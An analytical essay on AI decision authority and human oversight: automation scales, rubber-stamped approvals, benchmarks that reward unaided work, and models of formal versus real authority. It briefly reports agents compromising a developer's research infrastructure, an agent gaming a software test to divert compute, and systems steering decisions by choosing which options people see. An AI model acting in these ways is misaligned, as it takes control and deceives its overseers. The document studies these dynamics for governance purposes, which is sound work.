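# How the goal of reducing human intervention in AI decisions shapes governance arrangements

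## Decision authority and how people and machines divide it

Decision authority is the power to settle a matter so that the outcome takes effect. A loan officer who approves an application exercises it, and so does a computer program that approves one without human review. A program that only calculates a credit score does not, at least formally. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions like these, and much AI research aims to build systems that can settle more of them without a person. Laws, procedures and job roles exist to keep people in control of the same decisions. How much control people keep depends partly on how much authority the rules give a system and partly on how staff work with it, so people can have more or less control in practice than the rules give them.

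### What a system can do, may do and does

Discussions of the subject tend to use the word "autonomy", which does not distinguish between what a system can do, what it is allowed to do and what it does in practice.

An AI system can be able to do a task without having permission to do it. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a machine that can administer medication but is not authorised to do so in a clinic. Similarly, permission for a robot to run unsupervised in a warehouse does not automatically extend to a care home, though its abilities are the same in both. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, websites or messages) separately on their technical ability and on how independently they are permitted to act. In its worked example, a company's data-engineering agent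 has a high ability rating but a deliberately lower permitted level, set by weighing the risk, how easily someone could undo a mistake and how ready the organisation was. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar point about design in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have plenty on a simple, well-defined task.

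The decisions an AI system is permitted to make can differ from those it influences in practice, and the difference can be hard to see. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026), a study of supply chains, treats authority as the set of decisions an agent has permission to make, and autonomy as how independently it makes them in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, describes two ways a system's influence can exceed its permission. The system may have more technical access than it is authorised to use. For example, a program might hold the password to a payment system that company policy forbids it to use. The system may also sway the person who has formal authority over the decision.

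Granted authority means the decisions that law, policy or product settings allow a system to make without a person. Exercised authority means the decisions the system makes in practice, including those a person approves without examining them.

Researchers have proposed measures of "autonomy" that capture different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "assisted evaluation" in which testers run an agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human help step by step until it reaches a pass mark. This finds the least help the agent needs, which mostly reflects its ability. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent's code for the impact the agent can have and the oversight built into it, without running the agent. Because their method assesses the design, it comes closest to measuring granted authority. Only Trumpler and colleagues measure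 autonomy in practice, by counting how often an agent receives a task outright, stops to consult someone, or works on it jointly. They tested their score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise in which each company along a supply chain decides how much stock to order. Autonomy was only weakly linked to cost. More of it helped the companies furthest from the customer and hurt those nearest, which is some evidence that independence and competence are separate properties.

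### Scales of automation

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how an operator and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle and its sensors and mechanical arms. At the same laboratory, an operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, then press a button to give the computer control until the nut came free. The scale's ten levels describe how much control can pass to the computer. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made standard in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

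| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives no help | makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | offers a full set of options | chooses |
| 3 | narrows the options to a few | chooses |
| 4 | suggests one option | decides whether to follow it |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if the person approves | approves or refuses |
| 6 | acts after a limited time for a veto | may veto within that time |
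| 7 | acts, then always reports | learns afterwards |
| 8 | acts, and reports if asked | has to ask |
| 9 | acts, and reports if it decides to | may never learn |
| 10 | decides everything and acts | has no part |

A single level of automation describes most jobs only crudely, so Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. In a loan office, software might collect bank records and estimate the risk of default with no human help, while an officer decides whether to lend and a clerk releases the money. Automation is then high for the first two functions and low for the last two. But if the officer sees only a risk score, the analysis has already settled much of the decision, even though the officer formally makes it.

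Critics object that a single scale of automation levels also implies that more automation must mean less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

Feng and colleagues defined five levels by the user's role rather than from the machine's point of view. To illustrate them, they vary only that role and keep the agent, its tools and the request fixed. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An *operator* plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A *collaborator* splits the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A *consultant* leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which asks for preferences along the way; the consultant can pause it and request changes but may have no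 means of taking over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs sign-off, for instance on a login or the format of the report. An *observer* receives the finished report and can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

This scale becomes harder to apply at the approver's role. Someone has to decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and if the agent decides, its own judgement partly sets the limits of its authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this as an open question, along with how to stop users from approving things without thinking. It also acknowledges that an agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed poses a similar risk to one that needs none.

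That concession applies to all of these scales when people use them to classify a design. A loan system that waits for an officer's approval sits at level 5 whether the officer studies each file or approves forty in a minute. The scales describe well how much authority a person is granted, but they are not much of a guide to how much the person exercises.

### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents more often use two phrases long used in the debate over autonomous weapons. A human "in the loop" must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" watches the system act and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

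*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the vague spatial metaphor of being "in" or "on" the loop with a question about cause: would the decision have gone through if the person had done nothing? If not, the person is in the loop. If so, the person is on the loop, able to redirect the process but not needed for it to run. On the ten-level scale, the change falls between level 5, where the computer needs approval, and level 6, where it can proceed unless the person vetoes the decision. Although this is only one step on the scale, it reverses what happens when the person is busy or asleep, because decisions that would have waited for approval go through instead.

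The same person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver has to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for that decision. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The question of whether a human is in the loop therefore has a useful answer only for a particular decision, not for the car as a whole.

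Nothing passes a gate without a human act, but a person can approve without judging, so an attentive person at a switch may protect people better. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, but they deny that a person who clicks "approve" without judging provides human oversight, which means monitoring a system with a real ability to correct, overrule or stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest form, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to review. The slowness contributes to this, because people sign faster when files are waiting. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence, also makes rubber-stamping more likely. This is also why some legal and ethical standards require more than a person's presence. The best-known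 of these standards is "meaningful human control" over weapons.

### Two gaps between the grant and its use

A lender's rules might let an AI system decide the 600 straightforward applications out of 1,000 and reserve the other 400 for staff, who see the system's recommendation before they decide.

Suppose the staff distrust the system and recheck 350 of its 600 cases by deciding each one afresh, and still judge the other 400 cases properly. The system then settles only 250 cases. The 350 rechecked cases are unused authority, meaning decisions that the system may settle alone but people still make or recheck.

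Now suppose instead that the staff are overloaded. They recheck none of the 600 cases delegated to the system, and they approve its recommendation in 380 of the 400 reserved cases without opening the file. In effect, the system decides 980 cases and people decide 20. In 380 of its cases, the system exercises authority beyond the grant, because the decision was reserved for a person who approved the recommendation without judging the case.

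Exercised authority equals granted authority, minus the unused part, plus the part beyond the grant. Awkwardly, the two gaps can cancel out. If staff recheck 350 of the 600 cases granted to the system and approve its decisions without review in 350 of the 400 reserved for them, the system still settles exactly 600.

| Staff behaviour | Granted | Unused | Beyond the grant | Exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
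| Follow the rules | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Recheck 350 | 600 | 350 | 0 | 250 |
| Approve 380 unread | 600 | 0 | 380 | 980 |
| Recheck 350, approve 350 unread | 600 | 350 | 350 | 600 |

The last lender looks compliant based on its totals, but its staff give their attention to the easy cases instead of the hard ones.

The two gaps need opposite remedies. When staff recheck decisions the system is authorised to make, the lender should find out how often the rechecks change the outcome. If they rarely do, staff can stop rechecking. If they often do, the system is worse than the rules assume, and the lender should reduce its authority. Adding reviewers would not help in either case. When the system in practice decides cases beyond its authority, the lender should either bring more human judgement to those cases or change the rules so that the system decides them openly, with whatever safeguards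 that requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what reviewers need: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. Urging overloaded staff to trust the system more would make their problem worse, and hiring one more person to sign forms would not fix it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes.

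The gaps are hard to tell apart from the records they leave. Rechecking takes hours and usually creates a record. Approving files without reading them creates the same record as careful review, a signature on each of the 400 files. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while actual control weakens.

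The obvious statistic to check is the approval rate, and it cannot settle the matter. If staff approve whatever they do not read, then

approval rate = 1 − (share of files read × share rejected among those read).

If overloaded staff open only the 20 files out of 400 that look odd, reject the recommendation in each, and approve the rest unread, the approval rate is 95%. The rate is the same if staff read all 400 files and reject 20, or read 40, reject half of those and approve the rest unread. A high approval rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

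Planting cases with a known answer gets around this. If a lender slips in ordinary-looking recommendations with flaws that any careful reader would catch, the share that staff reject is a fair estimate of how much they read and understand. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this test for AI developers, where people still make the major go-or-stop decisions, such as whether to release a model, but increasingly rely on work done by AI agents. The paper recommends that companies list the decisions reserved for people and report how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals. Similar tests already exist in other fields. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the inspectors already know. Pistillo and colleagues add that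 such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a simpler check, which is to audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the system and to require written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement.

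## Whether research on autonomous AI puts pressure on oversight

Oversight takes people's time, and much AI research aims to build systems that need less of it. This aim doesn't in itself weaken human control, since a lender that buys a more independent system can still send hard cases to staff. The research matters for oversight if it makes such arrangements harder to run or defend than cost-cutting or competition alone would.

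### How unaided work became a target

AI developers measure much of their progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two that bear on AI research. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and the model passes if its change fixes the bug and satisfies the project's own tests. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and checks whether it can reproduce the results. Models scored about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later. Neither test involves a person, so a model that stopped to ask what a bug report meant would get no answer and no credit.

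Suppose two coding agents each attempt 100 tasks. The first completes 46 correctly without help and gets the rest wrong. The second completes 40 correctly alone and another 30 after stopping to ask about a doubtful point. A test of unaided completion ranks the first agent higher, 46 to 40, because it counts the 30 tasks where the second agent asked a question as failures. But an employer with someone free to answer those questions would get 70 correct results from the second agent. Feng and colleagues suggest in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that this kind of testing is part of the reason developers keep concentrating on automation despite warnings about its risks.

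*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether AI agents can invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they have never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

OpenAI has made independence an explicit goal. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision. It also says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

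Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how much work agents do alone. In October they completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

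Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate can rise simply because they have learned which ones suit an agent. OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Work that looks finished can also need substantial correction by a person, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

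How OpenAI records human help is more revealing for oversight. The September report counts "interventions", and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one. This count doesn't separate corrections of serious mistakes from changes of direction that improved an already good result. If OpenAI wants fewer interventions, it should know which of the two kinds is decreasing.

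Google DeepMind similarly tracks how much coding its AI agents do alone. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reported that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's working code. But agents completed only 11.9% of code changes without a person's contribution in September, up from 7.5% in April. A person checks every change before release, so on paper the agents have no authority to release code. The 11.9% figure doesn't measure how closely people read the changes.

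Governments also fund this kind of work. In 2022, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced In the Moment, a programme on decisions with no agreed right answer. It starts with medical triage, where medics choose whom to treat first. Researchers try to identify the traits that people trust in a human decision-maker and then build algorithms that share them. Under DARPA's testing plan, triage professionals review sets of decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. An algorithm succeeds if these experts are willing to hand over the decision, which is a more demanding standard than a benchmark score because it depends on the judgement of people who know the job. But the experts consent in advance, and their consent doesn't determine who would oversee the algorithm when it meets a case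 unlike the ones they saw.

### Telling research apart from other causes

Companies would want to spend less on reviewers even if nobody did research on autonomy, and a firm whose rival ships products faster will be tempted to skip checks. Weaker oversight alone therefore does not show that the research is responsible, but the evidence should differ for each of the three causes. If cost-cutting is the cause, there should be fewer reviewers, or the change should follow a budget decision. If competition is the cause, checks should disappear soon after a rival's release, and organisations without rivals should mostly keep theirs. The research is the more likely cause if oversight weakens when systems become able to work longer alone, even where the number of reviewers is steady and no competitor is close.

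Management targets complicate this comparison. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers in some teams to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they submitted. Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews. A reviewer at either company might face a large amount of machine-written code because a manager set a quota, regardless of what the researchers were trying to achieve.

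Research on autonomous AI and pressure to cut costs also overlap as causes. Companies fund research on AI that works without human help largely because such AI saves money, so cost pressure may weaken oversight through this research. If so, a narrower question is more useful, which is whether oversight would have weakened as much if developers had put the same effort into AI that works well with people.

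### Decisions that outrun their reviewers

The research could weaken oversight most directly by increasing the volume of work to review. If agents produce more and the number of reviewers stays the same, each result gets less attention. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day in October, eleven times as much as in May. At peak times, two-thirds of them had four or more agents running at once. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only on review could, in principle, have watched all of this activity in May, but in October would have had about 84 minutes for each eight hours of agent work.

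Not everything AI agents do needs human supervision, and much of it is routine. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management studies, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The number depends on the task. When a computer can verify the result, as with a formal mathematical proof, one person can supervise a great deal of work. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs either a very reliable agent or a lot of expensive human attention.

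Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the way developers build agents for the pressure on oversight. Development teams mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from the system's quality. The predictable result, they argue, is that users have to follow long streams of plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than they can assess them.

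Science offers some evidence that oversight can come under pressure without cost-cutting. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It also calls for new ways to sustain peer review. A journal can run short of reviewers simply because it receives more papers. Still, this evidence is mostly a forecast from a company that builds the AI agents.

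A better test would follow the same reviewers before and after a more independent model arrives, and record how long they spend on each decision and how many planted errors they catch. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for a related purpose, to find out whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps pace as the research accelerates. To separate the effects of independence and ability, an organisation could also run one model at two settings, with frequent approvals for some teams and few for others. If reviewers fall behind only when approvals are few, the cause is the choice to let the model run alone, and a more capable model would not necessarily have the same effect.

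The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and noted that people remain involved even where agents have automated parts of it. Seven weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if agents speed up some steps while human involvement slows the rest. Reviewers would then face a surge of work at particular points, such as code review, well before the lab as a whole sped up.

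Companies can also add people. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September through hiring and transfers, which is hard to explain as simple cost-cutting. Agent activity has grown far more, elevenfold since May, although safety researchers do much besides reviewing what their colleagues' agents produce.

### Approval that looks like lost output

A required approval takes about the same time however fast the system is, so its share of the total time grows as the system gets faster. If an agent needs 60 minutes for a task and waits ten minutes for each of three approvals, waiting takes up a third of the 90 minutes. If the next version does the work in ten minutes, the same approvals take up three-quarters of the 40 minutes and become the main obstacle to finishing sooner.

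In its September report, OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Human judgement is likely to be one of them. A manager looking at a chart of tasks AI completed without human help could easily conclude that the human approvals need fixing.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that it is easy to overestimate how much a control slows research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it added security rules for experiments with a model called Astra, and in the following week the computing power allotted to Astra-class experiments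 fell by a further 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total use barely changed. Looking only at the restricted work would have exaggerated the loss. These security restrictions are only loosely comparable to case-by-case approvals, but they show that a leading developer accepted slower work for the sake of control.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that when a task has serious consequences, closely monitoring an agent can cost so much that giving the job to a person is cheaper. An approval step looks like pure waste only if you ignore the cost of mistakes.

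An organisation's stated reasons can help show whether it dropped an approval because of the research goal or to save on staff costs, for instance when a developer lets users skip most prompts, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's auto mode. Timing is also evidence. A change that follows a jump in unaided success suggests that research was the cause, while one that follows a budget cut or a rival's launch suggests another cause. The most convincing evidence would come from changing how success is measured. A company could give some teams credit for agents that ask well-judged questions, while others keep the unaided score and every team keeps its budget and deadlines. If the teams with the new measure kept more of their approvals, the old measure was partly responsible for the losses, but if approvals disappeared at the same rate everywhere, it probably wasn't.

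### Arguments about the rules

Developers might also use their results to argue for looser law. Once a system can do a job alone, a legal duty to have a person approve each decision starts to seem outdated, and companies have an interest in saying so. Some rules have already been loosened. In 2025, for example, Parliament relaxed Britain's limits on solely automated decisions. But a change in the law isn't evidence of who wanted it or why.

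The public statements of the leading developers offer little support for this theory. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI also wants the law to require AI labs to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. These statements deserve some weight because they invite burdens that the company didn't have to mention. But they don't settle the matter, because a duty to publish figures is much lighter than a duty to have a person approve decisions, and a company could sincerely support the first while opposing the second.

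Companies' submissions to lawmakers and regulators could show whether research on autonomous AI puts pressure on oversight. If a developer cites its agents' unaided success rate as the reason to drop a human check, its argument rests on the research. A bank that makes the same request for a ten-year-old scoring program more likely wants lower costs, and a company that points to the progress of foreign rivals is arguing from competition. It would also help to know whether companies that do no research on autonomy lobby just as hard. If they do, the research is probably a convenient argument for something companies wanted anyway.

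Critics push for tighter control, and their efforts are the easiest to link to the research itself. Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill in September 2026 to ban self-improving AI, iXBT reports. Such a ban targets a research aim, a choice that neither lower labour costs nor competition between companies would explain. The same article cites a Gladstone AI survey in which specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months unless government intervention slowed it. Forecasts like that give critics a reason to act before anything has gone wrong.

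Other demands for tighter rules have different origins. A union may want limits on AI because cost-cutting is taking its members' work, and a regulator may act because of an accident. One way to distinguish these demands from those prompted by research is to check whether the critics wanted the same rule before the layoffs or the accident. Khanna's bill has been announced but not passed, so in that case the research has so far produced political pressure but no new oversight.

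### Whether autonomy should be a goal at all

People who disagree about AI autonomy mostly accept that capable systems are coming, but they differ over whether those systems have to be independent.

Feng and colleagues think research on autonomous AI does not put pressure on oversight. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's ability. They also distinguish it from "agency", which depends on the actions available to an agent. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision. Developers can therefore limit an agent by taking away tools or by requiring it to consult someone. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers know how an agent behaves.

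This is right as a point about design, and DeepMind's practice of checking every code change is an example of a capable system kept under close supervision. It is less reassuring as a prediction. Each developer may be free to choose a low level of autonomy, but if buyers and benchmarks favour systems that need no help, most will probably choose a high one. The paper acknowledges some of this pressure when it attributes the focus on automation partly to how people test agents. Certificates might help, since they would let a buyer see the level and ask for a lower one.

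In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people rise as users give up more control to AI agents. At the top of their scale are fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code without limits set by a person. Safety worries them most, because safety failures can kill people and damage everything else that people value. They oppose developing fully autonomous agents but accept that less autonomous ones can be useful.

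OpenAI argues, though not in direct reply, that an automated researcher could also work on safety, help make AI systems act as people intend, and build defences against dangerous agents. If that is correct, refusing to build such systems would mean losing those benefits. But OpenAI adds that the benefits don't make rapid self-improvement an outcome to pursue, and it admits that nobody yet knows how to get all the way there safely. The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether people can check safety research done by an agent. If they can't, they would be relying on the system whose safety was in doubt.

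In the later paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are more practical. They ask developers to treat the needs of the person overseeing an agent as seriously as the agent's capability, for example by building in deliberate pauses at important points. An agent designed this way could still do a great deal, but it would take longer and so score worse on any measure of throughput.

THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft's draft code for its own models puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and should let a task fail rather than work around a rule. This conflicts with scoring models on unaided completion, because a model would lose points for obeying. The draft is weak evidence for now, because Microsoft had not used it in training when it appeared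 and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The evidence will be stronger if Microsoft keeps a model that follows the code and scores worse.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on research as a cause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their view fits the history of many workplace technologies. If they are right, hospitals, lenders and public agencies would have some time to redesign their reviewers' jobs. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a related disagreement about AI research itself. Some observers see the early stages of a self-improving loop, while others see AI tools as being as mundane as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

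However, organisations that build AI are among the fastest-moving. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October.

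## Why the right to overrule a system may go unused

To overrule a system sensibly, a person has to know enough about the case to see that the system is wrong, and finding out takes time. Economists studied this problem in human organisations long before anyone studied it in AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Similarly, a loan officer who approves a system's recommendations unread gives the system real authority over those cases and keeps only formal authority.

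### How a subordinate gains real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to decide and a subordinate proposes a project. The possible projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that nobody would choose one blindly. Both people can investigate, but greater effort is a greater burden. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the principal learns this, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal, because his favourite is still worth something to her. His proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

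Suppose the subordinate learns what he needs 90% of the time and the principal learns what she needs 60% of the time. His proposal prevails when he is informed and she is not, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This probability is his real authority. If the principal then takes on other duties and is informed only 10% of the time, his real authority rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The rules are the same, and she can still reject anything he proposes, but he now controls more than twice as many decisions.

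A principal has less reason to check a subordinate who is more capable or whose aims are closer to her own, because she gains less from investigating. Her favourite project earns her B, and the subordinate's favourite earns her αB, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how closely their interests match. If e is the probability that the subordinate is informed, knowing the projects' value is worth (1 − αe)B to her. When B is 100 and α is 0.8, this is 60 if he is informed half the time and 28 if he is informed 90% of the time. If α also rises to 0.95, it falls to 14.5.

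Urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, every week of investigation loses sales, so the principal investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without investigating at all. Giving more people the right to overrule may not help either. If several owners share the profit equally, each gains only a fraction of an investigation's benefit and may leave the work to the others. For the same reason, requiring two signatures on a loan could lead to less checking than requiring one.

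The right to refuse can still be useful to a principal who knows little. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one project would harm her but not the subordinate. She can withhold approval until he shows her evidence that his proposal isn't that one. A loan officer could similarly refuse any recommendation that comes without the income records behind it, provided she can check those records faster than the whole case.

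### What carries over to AI

A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has little reason to investigate, so he shows more initiative when she is too busy to check his work. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always overload its managers somewhat, because this makes their promise not to interfere credible. But software such as a credit model calculates the same score whether or not anyone reads it, so when an officer checks it less, the lender loses control and gains only the officer's time.

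*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the economic theory assumes a subordinate with interests of his own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still act in ways their users don't want. For AI, α is better understood as how well a system's training and instructions capture what its owner wants, which can be hard to judge. A manager can ask an employee whether he understands why something matters and correct him if he doesn't. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that people have to spell out such reasons for an AI agent beforehand, in a form that the agent can follow and they can later inspect.

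Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to companies that hand computing capacity to AI agents. In the model, an agent can divert some of that capacity towards a score its owner doesn't value, for instance by passing a software test without producing the intended software. The owner keeps formal authority but cannot reverse an allocation once the agent has carried it out, so a right to overrule is worth little by then.

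An AI system can also gain real authority by choosing which options a person sees. If a system offers a hospital manager three ways to cut waiting times, she may study all three carefully and never learn of a better fourth. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction to argue that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep the final sign-off.

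The model does not account for people who overrule a system without knowing much about the case, although some inspectors have freely overridden the algorithms meant to guide them.

### Motivating the person who works with the AI

A person who works with an AI needs motivation, even though the AI may not. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an employer who must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. In one example, a hiring manager works with software that filters job applicants. When the AI can identify the best choice, it picks the one the employer would want. The manager may have other preferences, including prejudices, but may also notice things about an applicant that are missing from the data.

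Learning the details of each case takes effort, and the employee's effort is wasted whenever the AI decides anyway. The employer therefore has to weigh the AI's better-aligned choices against the employee's incentive to learn.

The table shows an invented case in which the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, as in one of Athey and colleagues' examples. The employer values its own favourite option at 100 and the employee's favourite at 90. The employee values the employer's favourite half as much as their own. Without an AI, the employee learns enough to choose 80% of the time.

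| How often the AI finds the best option | Employee informed, if the employee decides | Value to employer | Employee informed, if the AI decides | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 72.0 | 80% | 72.0 |
| 30% | 68% | 70.8 | 56% | 65.3 |
| 60% | 56% | 76.8 | 32% | 71.5 |
| 95% | 42% | 92.9 | 4% | 95.2 |

If the AI finds the best option 30% of the time, this employer is better off without it, whoever has the final say, because the AI doesn't make up for the effort the employee stops making. At 60%, the AI is worth having, but only if the employee stays in charge. At 95%, the employer does best to let the AI decide. An employer may therefore have good reason to keep a person in charge and pay for a less reliable AI than the technology allows. Athey and colleagues also describe conditions in which the employer would choose an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the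 employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid them.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The AI costs nothing to run or improve, it learns either everything about a case or nothing, and everyone knows how often it succeeds. The employer cannot pay the employee to try harder, and can influence effort only by assigning the right to decide and by choosing the AI's quality or bias. If effort barely responds to the AI's quality, or if the employee's aims are far enough from the employer's, the employer always prefers a more reliable AI. In the basic version, the AI also never gives a confident wrong answer. This limits what the model can show about oversight, because catching such answers is much of a reviewer's job.

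In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar trade-off by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which wasn't obvious from the applications, according to an account quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than those with a lower-quality one. So the loss of effort can outweigh the gain from a better system, at least when people have something to add. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers decide how hard to try based on how good they believe the AI is, and that belief may be wrong.

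### When checking a case pays

A reviewer's choice about a single case comes down to a simple rule. Checking pays if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

Suppose a lender's system is wrong in 3% of cases, and each error that gets through costs 200. Checking a case costs 2 and catches half of the errors. A check then saves an expected 0.03 × 0.5 × 200 = 3, which is more than it costs. If a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, the expected saving falls to 1 and a sensible lender stops checking. The lender breaks even at an error rate of 2%.

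Around that point, a slightly more accurate system can let more errors through. At an error rate of 2.1%, reviewers check all 10,000 cases and catch half of the 210 errors, so 105 get through. At 1.9%, nobody checks, and all 190 get through. The lender still saves money, because it spends 20,000 less on checking and loses only 17,000 more to errors.

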